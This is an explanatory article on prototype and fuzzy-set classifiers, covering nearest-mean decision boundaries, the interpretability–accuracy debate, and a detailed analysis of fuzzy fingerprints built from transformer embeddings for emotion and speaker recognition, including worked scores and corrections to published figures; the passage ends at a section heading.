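# Prototype and fuzzy-set classifiers: how they explain their decisions and what accuracy they give up

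## What are prototype and fuzzy-set classifiers?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a news article or a photograph, to one of several classes. Prototype classifiers compare the input with a stored description of each class, such as the average of all its training examples, and pick the class whose description fits best. Fuzzy-set classifiers make a similar comparison using sets that things can belong to by degrees. Both ideas are older than today's neural networks, but researchers now often attach them to a neural network because a person can redo the comparison by hand, and the network's own last step offers no close equivalent.

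### Classification with a neural network

A typical neural text or image classifier has two pieces. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called the embedding, which is often several hundred numbers long. The output layer then turns the embedding into one score per class. For each class c it holds a list of weights w_c and an offset b_c, and it computes

s_c = w_c · z + b_c

where z is the embedding and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products". A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by the formula p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j), with the sum running over all classes. Scores of 4 and 3, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27. The class with the largest number wins.

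Developers usually start with a pretrained encoder rather than training one from scratch. One example is BERT, a Google language model that uses the transformer architecture, as nearly all current language models do. Developers add a new output layer and train it together with the encoder on labelled examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. If they train only the new layer and leave the encoder unchanged, the encoder is called frozen.

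Fine-tuned transformers are the standard a prototype classifier has to meet on text. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review since extended to methods published up to May 2026, recommends them over graph-based methods and prompted large generative models wherever enough labelled data exists. The reviewers also found that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same dataset and split differ by up to 13 percentage points, and they attribute much of this to settings such as the learning rate. A gap of one or two points between methods from different papers therefore means very little.

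Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high for a bad classifier when the classes differ in size. If 90 of 100 emails are ordinary and 10 are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every email ordinary has an accuracy of 90% but detects no fraud. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of emails given that label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of emails in the class that get the label). In this example, F1 is about 0.95 for ordinary emails and 0 for fraudulent ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.47.

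### Prototypes and fuzzy sets

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch did much to popularize the word "prototype". In the 1970s, she showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as by considering a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. This was hard to reconcile with the older view that a category is a list of conditions that every member meets equally.

Statisticians and engineers had reached a similar idea through more practical work. Nearest-mean classification stores the average of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. A version used for text is called the Rocchio classifier, after an algorithm for improving search results. Teuvo Kohonen's learning vector quantization, from the 1980s, also stores points to represent each class, but during training it moves them towards examples of their own class and away from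 examples of other classes.

"Prototype" can mean two things. A class prototype describes a whole class. A part-prototype describes a typical part, such as a bird's beak, which the classifier compares with parts of the input. The best-known classifier that uses part-prototypes is the image classifier ProtoPNet (2019). *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, makes the same distinction but uses "prototype" for both, as much of the literature does. Neither kind has to be a real example. A prototype can be the average of a thousand bird photographs, which is a brownish blur, or of a thousand embeddings, which is a list of numbers.

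Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer and mathematician, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't, while a fuzzy set contains it to a degree between 0 and 1, called the membership value. In the fuzzy set of tall people, someone who is 190 cm might have a membership value of 0.9 and someone who is 175 cm a value of 0.4. The 0.4 means that "tall" partly describes a known height, not that the person has a 40% probability of being tall.

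The usual way to intersect two fuzzy sets is to take the smaller of the two membership values for each element. Suppose a fuzzy set for the class "sport" contains "goal" to degree 1.0, "coach" to 0.8 and "league" to 0.6, and an article's own fuzzy set contains "goal" to 0.9, "coach" to 0.5 and "election" to 0.1. The intersection contains only "goal" to 0.9 and "coach" to 0.5, because "league" and "election" each have a value of 0 in one of the sets. Multiplying the values would also work, but with the minimum each result equals one of the two inputs, so a reader can see which set limited the match. Fuzzy fingerprints, which keep only the top-ranked features of a class, compare inputs with classes in this way, and fuzzy rules often combine their conditions by taking the same minimum.

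### A prototype classifier has a decision boundary too

Prototype classifiers divide their space with lines and planes, just as an ordinary output layer does, and a short derivation shows why.

Let a and b be the averages of classes A and B. An input x goes to A if its squared distance to a is smaller than its squared distance to b. Written out,

‖x − a‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a·x + ‖a‖²

and likewise for b. The term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels. The boundary, where the two distances are equal, is then

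2(b − a)·x = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

No squares of x remain, so this is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line, in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions.

For example, if A's average is (1, 1), B's average is (3, 2) and an input x is at (2, 1), the squared distance from x to A's average is 1² + 0² = 1, and to B's it is 1² + 1² = 2, so x goes to A. The boundary is the line 4x₁ + 2x₂ = 11. At x, the left side is 10, which is less than 11, so x is on A's side. The boundary passes through (2, 1.5), halfway between the two averages, and is perpendicular to the line joining them.

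The same algebra turns the classifier into an output layer. Each class has the weights 2m and the offset −‖m‖², where m is the class's average. Class A then scores 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is 4 for the input, and class B scores 6x₁ + 4x₂ − 13, which is 3. Softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, as in the earlier example. Nobody could be sure from the weights alone whether they came from a training procedure or from an average.

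An ordinary output layer gets its weights from a procedure that adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on the training examples. Anyone can print those weights, but they describe what separates the classes and need not resemble a typical member of any class. The nearest-mean boundary is computed from two averages, each taken over a list of examples, so a person can trace the boundary back to those examples. If A's average came from ten examples and someone adds an eleventh at (12, 1), the average moves to (2, 1) and the boundary becomes x₁ + x₂ = 4. That one stray example changes the class of an input at (2.5, 1) from B to A.

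The stray example also shows the weakness of the method, which is that the boundary always sits halfway between the averages, however the examples spread around them. If the members of A scatter widely and those of B cluster tightly, halfway is probably the wrong place. A trained output layer can move or tilt the boundary, which the nearest-mean rule cannot do.

### Inspectable, intelligible, faithful

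People often use "interpretable" and "transparent" to cover three properties that don't always occur together. A decision step is inspectable if a person can look at it and recompute it. An explanation is intelligible if its elements mean something to the person reading it, and faithful if it reports what determined the prediction. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) defines faithfulness similarly, as accuracy about the true computation.

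Predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years can serve as an example for all three. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model for this task that a learning algorithm found. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can understand the calculation and check it, and because the explanation is the model itself, it cannot be wrong about how the prediction was made.

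Suppose instead that an encoder turns each prisoner's file into 768 numbers, and a nearest-mean rule compares them with the averages for "arrested" and "not arrested". A person can still inspect this comparison by recomputing the two distances, and the explanation that the smaller one decides the outcome is faithful to that step. But if most of the difference comes from the 212th number, the explanation is not intelligible, because nobody knows what that number stands for.

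An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong about how a model works. Rudin describes a black box, meaning a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow, that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model built to explain the first could predict its outputs quite well with a rule based on race. That rule would wrongly imply that the first model uses race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use.

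In the nearest-mean case, the distances faithfully explain only the last step, and the encoder before it remains opaque. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, allow for this by separating fully interpretable models from those that people can follow only in part. Elhadri and colleagues point out a similar problem with part-prototypes, where a model can show which patch of a photograph matched which stored part without showing whether colour, shape or texture made them match.

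Different properties of an explanation also need different tests. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation alone and measure how closely they match the model's own predictions on new data. They state that this tests whether an explanation is informative. Testing whether people understand it requires experiments with people.

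### Must transparency cost accuracy?

The usual view is that a classifier must give up some accuracy to be explainable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, says that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models among the most explainable and deep networks among the most accurate. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows the same trade-off. Rudin's objection that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units is hard to answer.

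Rudin claims only that there need not be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that there often isn't one when the data are structured and the features are already meaningful, such as age or number of prior arrests. The three-rule model above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models did just as well.

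There is also a theoretical reason why this might be common. Finite data usually allow a large set of models that predict almost equally well, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. This is plausible, but those simple models could still be slightly less accurate than the best model, because the set includes any model within some chosen margin of the best. Rudin also concedes that finding a simple and accurate model can be computationally hard.

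Rudin also argues that being able to read a model helps people improve its results. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found and fixed errors in the data, which improved the results by much more. Benchmarks with fixed data cannot measure this benefit, so the evidence for it comes mostly from experience on projects like this one.

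There is now a good deal of evidence on how accurate readable models are on tabular data, most of it about additive models, which sum one curve per feature so that a person can plot and read each curve. These are not prototype classifiers, but researchers have compared them with neural networks more widely than any other readable model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against five black boxes on 20 datasets and found them competitive. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner, though networks tended to do relatively better with more data and more features. The median dataset had only 1,400 rows and seven features, and most networks whose depth was reported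 had a single hidden layer, so the review is weak evidence about modern deep learning.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tests an additive model that also includes a term for every pair of features. Across a benchmark of 300 datasets, the model came 11th of 29 methods on regression and 7th of 32 on classification. When tested on whole regions of the data that had been cut from training, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. However, the pairs make the model harder to read, because 20 features produce 190 pairs, each with its own surface to look at.

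Some studies do show a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting jointly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque combinations of models beat single trees and rule lists by a limited margin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback in training time, which was much longer for methods that allow only very small models.

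Raw data such as text, images and sound are different, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here. They maintain that interpretable networks can match opaque ones, but they also say that the definition of interpretability changes for such data, and much of the dispute depends on that concession. A network that shows which image parts it matched is much less transparent than a list of three rules. Elhadri and colleagues, who studied such networks, still list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons few people use them.

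On text, the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Sada (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, compared Naive Bayes, which works from word counts, with a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports results for a linear model on weighted word counts and for RoBERTa, an improved BERT. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways to tell AI-written text from human writing, one using more than 930 readable features, such as punctuation and parts of speech, and the other using a fine-tuned language model.

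| Task | Measure | Simple or readable features | Fine-tuned network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | accuracy | 89.1% | 90.6% | Sada |
| Offensive language | accuracy | 79.0% | 87.8% | *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* |
| Amazon dataset | accuracy | 57.4% | 73.0% | *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* |
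| AI-written text, many sources | F1 | 77.9 | 98.0 | Dugan and colleagues |
| Peer reviews written by GPT-4o | F1 | 99.6 | 100 | Dugan and colleagues |

Accuracy is probably similar on news topics because single words reveal so much about the topic. An article containing "goalkeeper" is about sport, and word order hardly matters. Counting words loses a lot of information when the category depends on how the words combine.

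Dugan and colleagues also tested a method that falls between the two columns. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the team kept only the features whose descriptions predicted their activity well. A linear classifier using those features scored an F1 of 91.0 on text like its training data, while the fine-tuned network scored 98.0. On a test set drawn from different sources, the classifier scored 92.2 and the network 75.2. A person can read which features were active and how much each one counted, but the features still come from a language model, and a person can't read how it came to activate them.

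## How does a fuzzy fingerprint classify a text?

A fuzzy fingerprint is a ranked list of a class's most prominent features, each with a membership value that depends only on its rank. To classify a text, the method makes the same kind of list for it and picks the class whose list overlaps most with the text's. The first fingerprints used words as features, but recent ones use positions in an embedding, which makes the classifier more accurate but the lists much harder to read. João Paulo Carvalho, of the INESC-ID research institute in Lisbon, has co-written papers on every stage of the method's development, from 2011 to 2026.

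### Fingerprints made of words

In *Authorship Identification and Author Fuzzy “Fingerprints”*, Homem and Carvalho (2011) tried to identify who wrote newspaper articles, using 5,177 articles by 87 writers from the Portuguese daily *Público*. They built the fingerprints from the older half of each writer's articles. For each writer, they counted words and punctuation marks, ranked them by count and kept the top k. They then replaced each word's count with a membership value based on its rank, because in their experiments the order seemed to matter more than the exact frequency.

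Homem and Carvalho's simplest membership function falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The one that worked best on words drops steeply from 1 to 0.2 over the first fifth of the list and then slowly to 0, so a writer's most common words get most of the weight. To identify the writer of a new article, they made a fingerprint of the article and compared it with a known writer's fingerprint. For each word on both lists, they took the smaller of the two membership values, then divided the sum of these values by k. This worked better than Burrows's Delta, a standard way of comparing writers by their word frequencies.

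Each fingerprint depends only on its writer's own articles, so adding an 88th writer leaves the other 87 fingerprints unchanged. Training an output layer, by contrast, adjusts the weights of all classes together. A person can also read the lists, although the top entries for most writers are presumably commas and the Portuguese for "the" and "of". In *Web User Identification with Fuzzy Fingerprints*, Homem and Carvalho applied the same idea to logs of web use, matching them with the fingerprints of known users.

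*Twitter Topic Fuzzy Fingerprints* (Rosa, Batista and Carvalho, 2014) adapted the method to tweets. Only about 16% of tweets carried a hashtag, so anyone studying a topic also had to find the untagged tweets about it. The team built one fingerprint per trending hashtag and made two changes to the method. The first lowers the rank of words that occur in many topics by multiplying each word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of topics and n is the number in which the word occurs. In an example with three topics, one topic contains "help" three times and "australia" twice, but "help" also occurs in a second topic, while "australia" occurs in only one. The weighted count is 3 × log(3/2), or about 0.53, for "help" and 2 × log(3), or about 0.95, for "australia", so "australia" ranks higher.

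The second change was to the comparison, because a tweet has too few words to rank. Rosa and colleagues added up the topic's membership values for the words in the tweet and divided by the highest total a tweet of that length could reach. They assigned the tweet to the topic if the result was at least 0.15. Their best result needed only fifteen words per topic, a list a person can read in a few seconds. In the illustration, the list for #haiti starts with "earthquake".

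Fingerprints for company descriptions were much longer. Batista and Carvalho (2015), in *Text based classification of companies in CrunchBase*, sorted companies into more than 40 categories and found that fingerprints beat the other techniques they tried. Felgueiras, Batista and Carvalho (2020), in *Creating Classification Models from Textual Descriptions of Companies Using Crunchbase*, used over 400,000 companies and 46 categories. Fingerprints came within a point of a support vector machine, a common text classifier, at picking one correct category, and ran 16 times faster. But when used to decide separately whether each category applied, they produced about four wrong categories for every right one. With k = 4,000, the 46 lists can hold up to 184,000 entries, so hardly anyone would read them all, even though each entry is a readable word.

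### Fingerprints made from embeddings

Fine-tuned transformers later overtook word-based fingerprints in accuracy. In response, Pereira, Ribeiro and colleagues made fingerprints from a transformer's embeddings (*Fuzzy Fingerprinting Transformer Language-Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, 2023). Their classifier labels each line of a conversation with one of six emotions or as neutral. They used the DailyDialog dataset, which comes from websites for people practising English. Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho described the same method in more detail and added a second dataset, MELD, from the sitcom *Friends* (*Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, 2026).

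The encoder is RoBERTa, and it receives the line to classify together with some of the lines before it. Its embedding has 768 numbers, or 1,024 in the larger version of the model. Each position in the embedding is a unit, and the number there is the unit's activation. The procedure for building the fingerprints is:

1. Fine-tune the encoder with an ordinary output layer.
2. Discard the output layer and keep the encoder as it is.
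3. Run all the training examples of one class through the encoder and add up their embeddings, unit by unit.
4. Rank the units from the highest total to the lowest.
5. Keep the top k units and give the rest a membership value of 0.
6. Give the unit at rank i the membership value μ_i = 1 − a(i − 1)/k.

Steps 3 to 6 produce one fingerprint per class. A new input gets a fingerprint in the same way, except that there is only one embedding and so nothing to add up. The similarity between the class fingerprint C and the input fingerprint x is

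sim(C, x) = (1/N) Σ min(C_v, x_v)

where the sum runs over all units v, C_v and x_v are the unit's two membership values, and N is a constant, often k. The class with the highest similarity wins. The number a sets how quickly membership falls with rank. Pereira and colleagues use 0.8, so the top unit gets 1 and the last unit kept gets a little over 0.2. They choose k by trying several values on validation data.

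The encoder has to learn to separate the classes through the temporary output layer in step 1, because it can't be trained on the fingerprints directly. Neural networks learn from small changes in the error, but a small change in an activation usually leaves the ranking, and so the fingerprint, unchanged. Relying on the output layer also weakens an advantage of the word version. A developer could still add a class without changing the other fingerprints, but the encoder would not have been trained to distinguish that class from the others.

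Adding up the embeddings in step 3 ranks the units in the same order as averaging them, because averaging divides every total by the same number. A fingerprint therefore keeps only part of the class average that the nearest-mean classifier uses. It also doesn't reflect the size of the class. In DailyDialog, 83% of lines are neutral and about 0.1% express fear, but both classes get a list of k units.

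Rosa and colleagues lowered the rank of words that appear in many classes, but this procedure does not do the same for units. In the seven-unit fingerprints that Pereira and colleagues print for DailyDialog, unit 588 ranks first or second for disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. When it is active, it raises all five scores by similar amounts, so it hardly helps to choose among them. Pereira and colleagues suggest using it in a first stage that separates emotional lines from neutral ones. But the unit is missing from the anger fingerprint, so such a stage might miss angry lines.

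Other papers change some of the steps. Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025), in *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, try to identify which sitcom character speaks a line. They add up the absolute values of activations, so −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. *Information retrieval using fuzzy fingerprints*, by Raposo, Carvalho and colleagues, also uses absolute values, but it fingerprints single documents and search queries rather than classes. Both papers use a membership function that drops steeply at first, much like the best one from 2011.

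Raposo and colleagues also tried a triangular function, which peaks partway down the ranking. With an encoder trained for search, this function cut mean average precision, a measure of how highly the relevant documents rank, from 0.237 to 0.054 at the same setting of a.

### A worked example

With k = 7, the membership values for ranks 1 to 7 are 1, 0.89, 0.77, 0.66, 0.54, 0.43 and 0.31. In rank order, the anger fingerprint in DailyDialog consists of units 8, 679, 204, 292, 651, 573 and 111, and the neutral fingerprint consists of units 217, 644, 541, 718, 401, 330 and 426.

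Pereira and colleagues compare two requests for the same files. "You still have not given me those files I've asked you for" has the fingerprint 8, 679, 309, 624, 292, 76, 134. The politer "Don't forget to give me the files I've asked you for" has the fingerprint 330, 644, 541, 217, 114, 426, 211. The table lists every unit that either sentence shares with a class.

| Line | Class | Unit | Value in line | Value in class | Smaller value |
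|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You still have not… | Anger | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| You still have not… | Anger | 679 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| You still have not… | Anger | 292 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| You still have not… | Fear | 624 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Don't forget… | Neutral | 330 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Don't forget… | Neutral | 644 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Don't forget… | Neutral | 541 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
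| Don't forget… | Neutral | 217 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Don't forget… | Neutral | 426 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The first line scores (1 + 0.89 + 0.54)/7 = 0.35 for anger and 0.31/7 = 0.04 for fear. The second scores 3.06/7 = 0.44 for neutral. All the other scores are 0. The dataset labels the first line neutral, so classifying it as anger counts as an error. The researchers argue that the label may be wrong, and the line does sound annoyed.

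A score of 0.35 is out of a maximum of 0.66, because the seven membership values add up to 4.6 and two identical fingerprints would score 4.6/7. Raposo and colleagues divide by the total of the membership values instead of by 7, so a perfect match scores 1. On that scale, the two lines would score 0.53 and 0.67.

Some of the printed scores are wrong. Pereira and colleagues give the first line a fear score of 0, although unit 624 is on both lists. They also give the line "You can do it!" a happiness score of 0.04, which would fit if it shared one unit with the MELD happiness fingerprint. It shares two, so the score should be 0.11.

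The original 2023 table, which uses k = 10 and no division, does show a match between the first line and fear, but its numbers are wrong too. Pereira and colleagues printed 0.1 for fear, but the lists share units 8, 292 and 624, which give 0.7. They also printed 1 instead of 3.2 for anger, and 1.4 instead of 3.9 for the politer line's neutral score. No single constant N would turn the correct sums into the printed ones. None of these errors changes which class wins, and anyone with the lists can find them, which shows that this step can be inspected.

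### What the ranking discards

Ranking discards the size of the activations. If the three most active units in one input have activations of 5.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and the same units in another have 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, both inputs get the same top three membership values. Yet one unit dominates the first input, while a tiny change could reorder all three in the second. With k = 7, a unit's membership also drops from 0.31 to zero when it slips from seventh place to eighth, however small the change in its activation.

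Versions differ in how they treat negative activations. Pereira and colleagues rank activations with their signs, so a strongly negative unit comes last and is left out of the fingerprint, although an output layer could use it as evidence for a class by giving it a negative weight. Ranking by absolute value keeps the unit, but the fingerprint then doesn't record its sign.

Ranking an embedding's numbers by absolute value instead of signed value can change the similarity substantially. Raposo and colleagues compare the embeddings A = (0.7, −0.5, 0.2, −0.8, −0.1) and B = (0.0, −0.2, 0.1, −0.9, 0.1) using k = 3. The fourth number has the largest absolute value in both, so it comes first in both fingerprints, and the similarity is 0.87. Ranking by signed value would drop the fourth number from both fingerprints and lower the similarity to 0.27.

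Absolute values have the opposite problem. If B's fourth number were 0.9 instead of −0.9, the similarity would still be 0.87, even though the dot product of A and B would fall from 0.83 to −0.61. Similarly, when a class fingerprint is built, a unit that is 0.9 in half of the examples and −0.9 in the other half has a signed total of 0, but its absolute total could put it at the top of the list.

The order alone still seems to hold a lot of information. In the search experiment, the best fingerprints reached a mean average precision of 0.237, close to the 0.260 of the full embeddings.

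### What a user can see

For each input, a user can see a score for every class, the units the input shares with each class, and how much each shared unit adds to that class's score. Units can only add to a score, so the sum is easy to follow.

An output layer's score, like the fingerprint's, is a sum with one term per unit, and anyone can print those terms. Pereira and colleagues' contrasting view, that output layers entangle all the weights in a single decision boundary, therefore seems overstated. The fingerprint's advantage is that its terms are never negative and, when k is small, most are zero. But the example of seven units is only an illustration. The best results needed k = 300 out of 768 on DailyDialog and k = 800 out of 1,024 on MELD. At those sizes, the list of shared units can run to hundreds of numbers, none with a known meaning.

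Large fingerprints also overlap by chance, because all classes and inputs draw on the same fixed pool of units. Word fingerprints had no such pool. Two random choices of 300 units out of 768 share about 117, and with a = 0.8 and division by k they score about 0.18 on average. For 800 out of 1,024, the chance score is about 0.36, while a perfect match scores only 0.60. One MELD line, in which a character cheers people on to "get that ball", scores 0.50 for happiness and between 0.40 and 0.43 for every other class. A user who doesn't know the chance score could easily take 0.40 for a fairly good match, when it is only slightly better than chance.

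The gap between the top scores is therefore more informative than their level. "I'm a little nervous" scores 0.38 for fear and 0.36 for neutral, so the classifier came close to choosing neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues report an even closer case among the *Friends* characters. "Great! Just give me a sec to change film", a line almost anyone could have said, scores 0.365 for Joey and 0.360 for "other", the correct answer. The lowest of the seven scores is 0.335. When the researchers removed lines whose top scores were close together, accuracy on the remaining lines rose steadily, so near ties help flag doubtful predictions. The scores from an ordinary output layer would allow the same kind of filter.

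## How much accuracy does a fuzzy fingerprint lose?

A fuzzy fingerprint loses very little accuracy when it replaces only the output layer of a fine-tuned transformer. In tests on recognizing emotions and speakers in dialogue, the results range from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of about 2, and the gains are small enough to be due to chance. However, reaching these scores takes fingerprints of several hundred units, and all of the scores depend on the transformer. Without one, a fingerprint would probably lose much more accuracy on most tasks.

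### Results on two dialogue datasets

Pereira and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison in their 2026 paper on emotions in conversation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with an ordinary output layer, then classified the test lines once with that layer and once with fingerprints in its place. They did this with five random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and averaged the scores. They used DailyDialog, which has about 103,000 lines, and MELD, which has about 13,700.

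| Dataset | Classifier | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Output layer | 54.95 | 49.29 | 51.23 |
| DailyDialog | Fingerprints, k = 300 | 52.54 | 51.97 | 51.89 |
| MELD | Output layer | 49.86 | 46.04 | 46.94 |
| MELD | Fingerprints, k = 800 | 47.97 | 47.84 | 47.13 |

On both datasets, the fingerprints have higher recall and lower precision than the output layer. This is probably because the output layer was trained on mostly neutral lines and is biased towards "neutral", while a fingerprint doesn't depend on how common its class is. The fingerprints therefore assign rare emotions more often, and are wrong more often when they do.

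The clearest case is disgust in DailyDialog, where recall rose from 25% to 29% but precision fell from 49% to 38%. The test set has 47 disgust lines, so the fingerprints found about two more of them per run and wrongly flagged roughly ten more lines. That might be acceptable if a person reviews every flagged line, but probably not if the labels go into statistics unchecked.

More than half of the macro-F1 gain on DailyDialog comes from fear, whose F1 rose from 39.4 to 42.1. The test set has only 17 fear lines, but macro-F1 gives them as much weight as the more than 6,000 neutral ones. Over five runs, which makes 85 chances to find a fear line, the output layer found 31 and the fingerprints found 37, or about one more per run. On MELD, F1 rose for fear, disgust and happiness but fell for the other four classes.

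Pereira and colleagues don't report plain accuracy, but it can be calculated from the recall and size of each class. The fingerprints slightly improved another measure but lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on DailyDialog and 1 point on MELD. Accuracy fell because neutral lines are so common that slightly lower recall on them outweighs the gains on other classes.

Pereira and colleagues report that weighted-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size, rose on MELD from 62.63 with the output layer to 62.94 with the fingerprint. Their own scores for each emotion imply that it fell by about 0.2 points. The fingerprint's 62.94 matches those scores, but the output layer's 62.63 doesn't, perhaps because it comes from an earlier set of runs.

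### Could the gain be chance?

Pereira and colleagues note that macro-F1 can vary between seeds by about as much as the improvements they report over other systems. In their 2023 paper, they still called the gain of 0.66 on DailyDialog significant, because competing systems often differ by less than a point and they had averaged five runs. Those reasons are not a statistical test, and neither paper gives the scores of the individual runs or their spread.

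The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests. Both classifiers use the same five seeds, and the fingerprints use an encoder that the output layer helped to train, so an encoder that happens to train well should raise both scores. The variation that matters is in the difference between the two scores, which probably varies less from run to run than either score does. But without the five differences, nobody can tell whether the fingerprints scored higher in all five runs or only three.

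The choice of k is another reason for caution. Pereira and colleagues say they chose k on validation data, but on each dataset the score they report is also the highest of the twelve they list for different values of k. On MELD, only k = 700 and k = 800 beat the output layer, and the other ten values scored lower. The DailyDialog result depends less on the choice of k, since all five values from 200 upwards beat the output layer.

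The two classifiers also disagreed on only 69 of roughly 7,700 test lines in DailyDialog, which is less than 1%, so I would call them tied.

### Which labels do experts prefer?

Pereira and colleagues gave those 69 lines to three experts in computational linguistics. The experts saw each line with up to three earlier lines of the conversation and chose between the two classifiers' labels, shown in random order. In one example, a speaker whose companion won't come on holiday says, "I really don't have much more to say to you at all!" The experts chose anger, the fingerprint's label, over neutral.

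Overall, the experts' choice matched the fingerprints on about 41 lines (59%) and the output layer on about 28 (41%). If the experts had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time (two-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.15). The 95% confidence interval for the fingerprints' share runs from about 47% to 71%. The result leans towards the fingerprints, but it is too weak to show that they align more closely with human judgement.

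The design may also have favoured the fingerprints, which choose an emotion over "neutral" more often than the output layer does. People were told to choose the emotion that best described the speaker's feeling, so they may well have avoided "neutral" when the other option was at all plausible. If so, any classifier that overused emotional labels would do well.

The output layer matches the dataset's labels slightly more often than the fingerprints do, hence the small drop in accuracy. Pereira and colleagues argue that some of those labels are wrong, and for some lines their argument is reasonable. For example, the dataset labels "I wish the politicians would quit digging up dirt about each other's past" as neutral, while the fingerprints label it as disgust, which seems at least as good an answer.

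The experts judged which answer was better without seeing a fingerprint, so the study can't show whether the explanation behind an answer helped anyone or made sense to them.

### How many units does the score need?

The macro-F1 scores below show how performance depends on k. Dashes mark sizes that Pereira and colleagues did not report for that dataset.

| Units kept (k) | DailyDialog | MELD |
|---|---|---|
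| 1 | 11.67 | 10.40 |
| 5 | 17.22 | – |
| 10 | 20.04 | 32.36 |
| 25 | 27.21 | – |
| 50 | 33.78 | 40.54 |
| 100 | 47.52 | 46.32 |
| 150 | 51.17 | – |
| 200 | 51.34 | 46.54 |
| 300 | 51.89 | 46.88 |
| 800 | – | 47.13 |
| All (768 or 1,024) | 51.39 | 46.81 |
| Output layer | 51.23 | 46.94 |

A program that always answers "neutral" is a useful baseline. On DailyDialog, it has 83% precision and 100% recall for the neutral class, which gives an F1 of 0.91. It scores 0 on the other six classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.91/7, or about 13 on the table's scale. One-unit fingerprints score below this baseline, and ten-unit fingerprints beat it by only 7 points.

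The seven-unit fingerprints that Pereira and colleagues show readers would therefore probably score between 17 and 20 on DailyDialog. The published score of 51.89 came from fingerprints more than 40 times as long.

Short fingerprints probably fail because they rarely overlap. Two random sets of seven units out of 768 share only 0.06 units on average. Many lines must match no class, or match one on a single unit, which leaves the classifier with almost no evidence. Longer lists give every class a score above zero, so the decision can rest on many small differences.

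A smaller k allows some compromise between accuracy and readability. With k cut to 100, the fingerprints score 0.6 points below the output layer on MELD and 3.7 points below it on DailyDialog. The seven fingerprints then have 700 entries in total instead of 2,100 or 5,600, which is still a lot to read.

Harder tasks seem to need longer fingerprints. Ribeiro et al. report this as a weakness of the method and try to fix it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best. They say it produced smaller fingerprints that scored higher than both larger ones made in the usual way and conventional transformer classifiers. The new fingerprints are probably harder to interpret, because an ordinary fingerprint lists the units most active in a class, while the genetic algorithm could pick units for how well they separate the classes, much as training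 does for an output layer.

### Does the fuzzy part matter?

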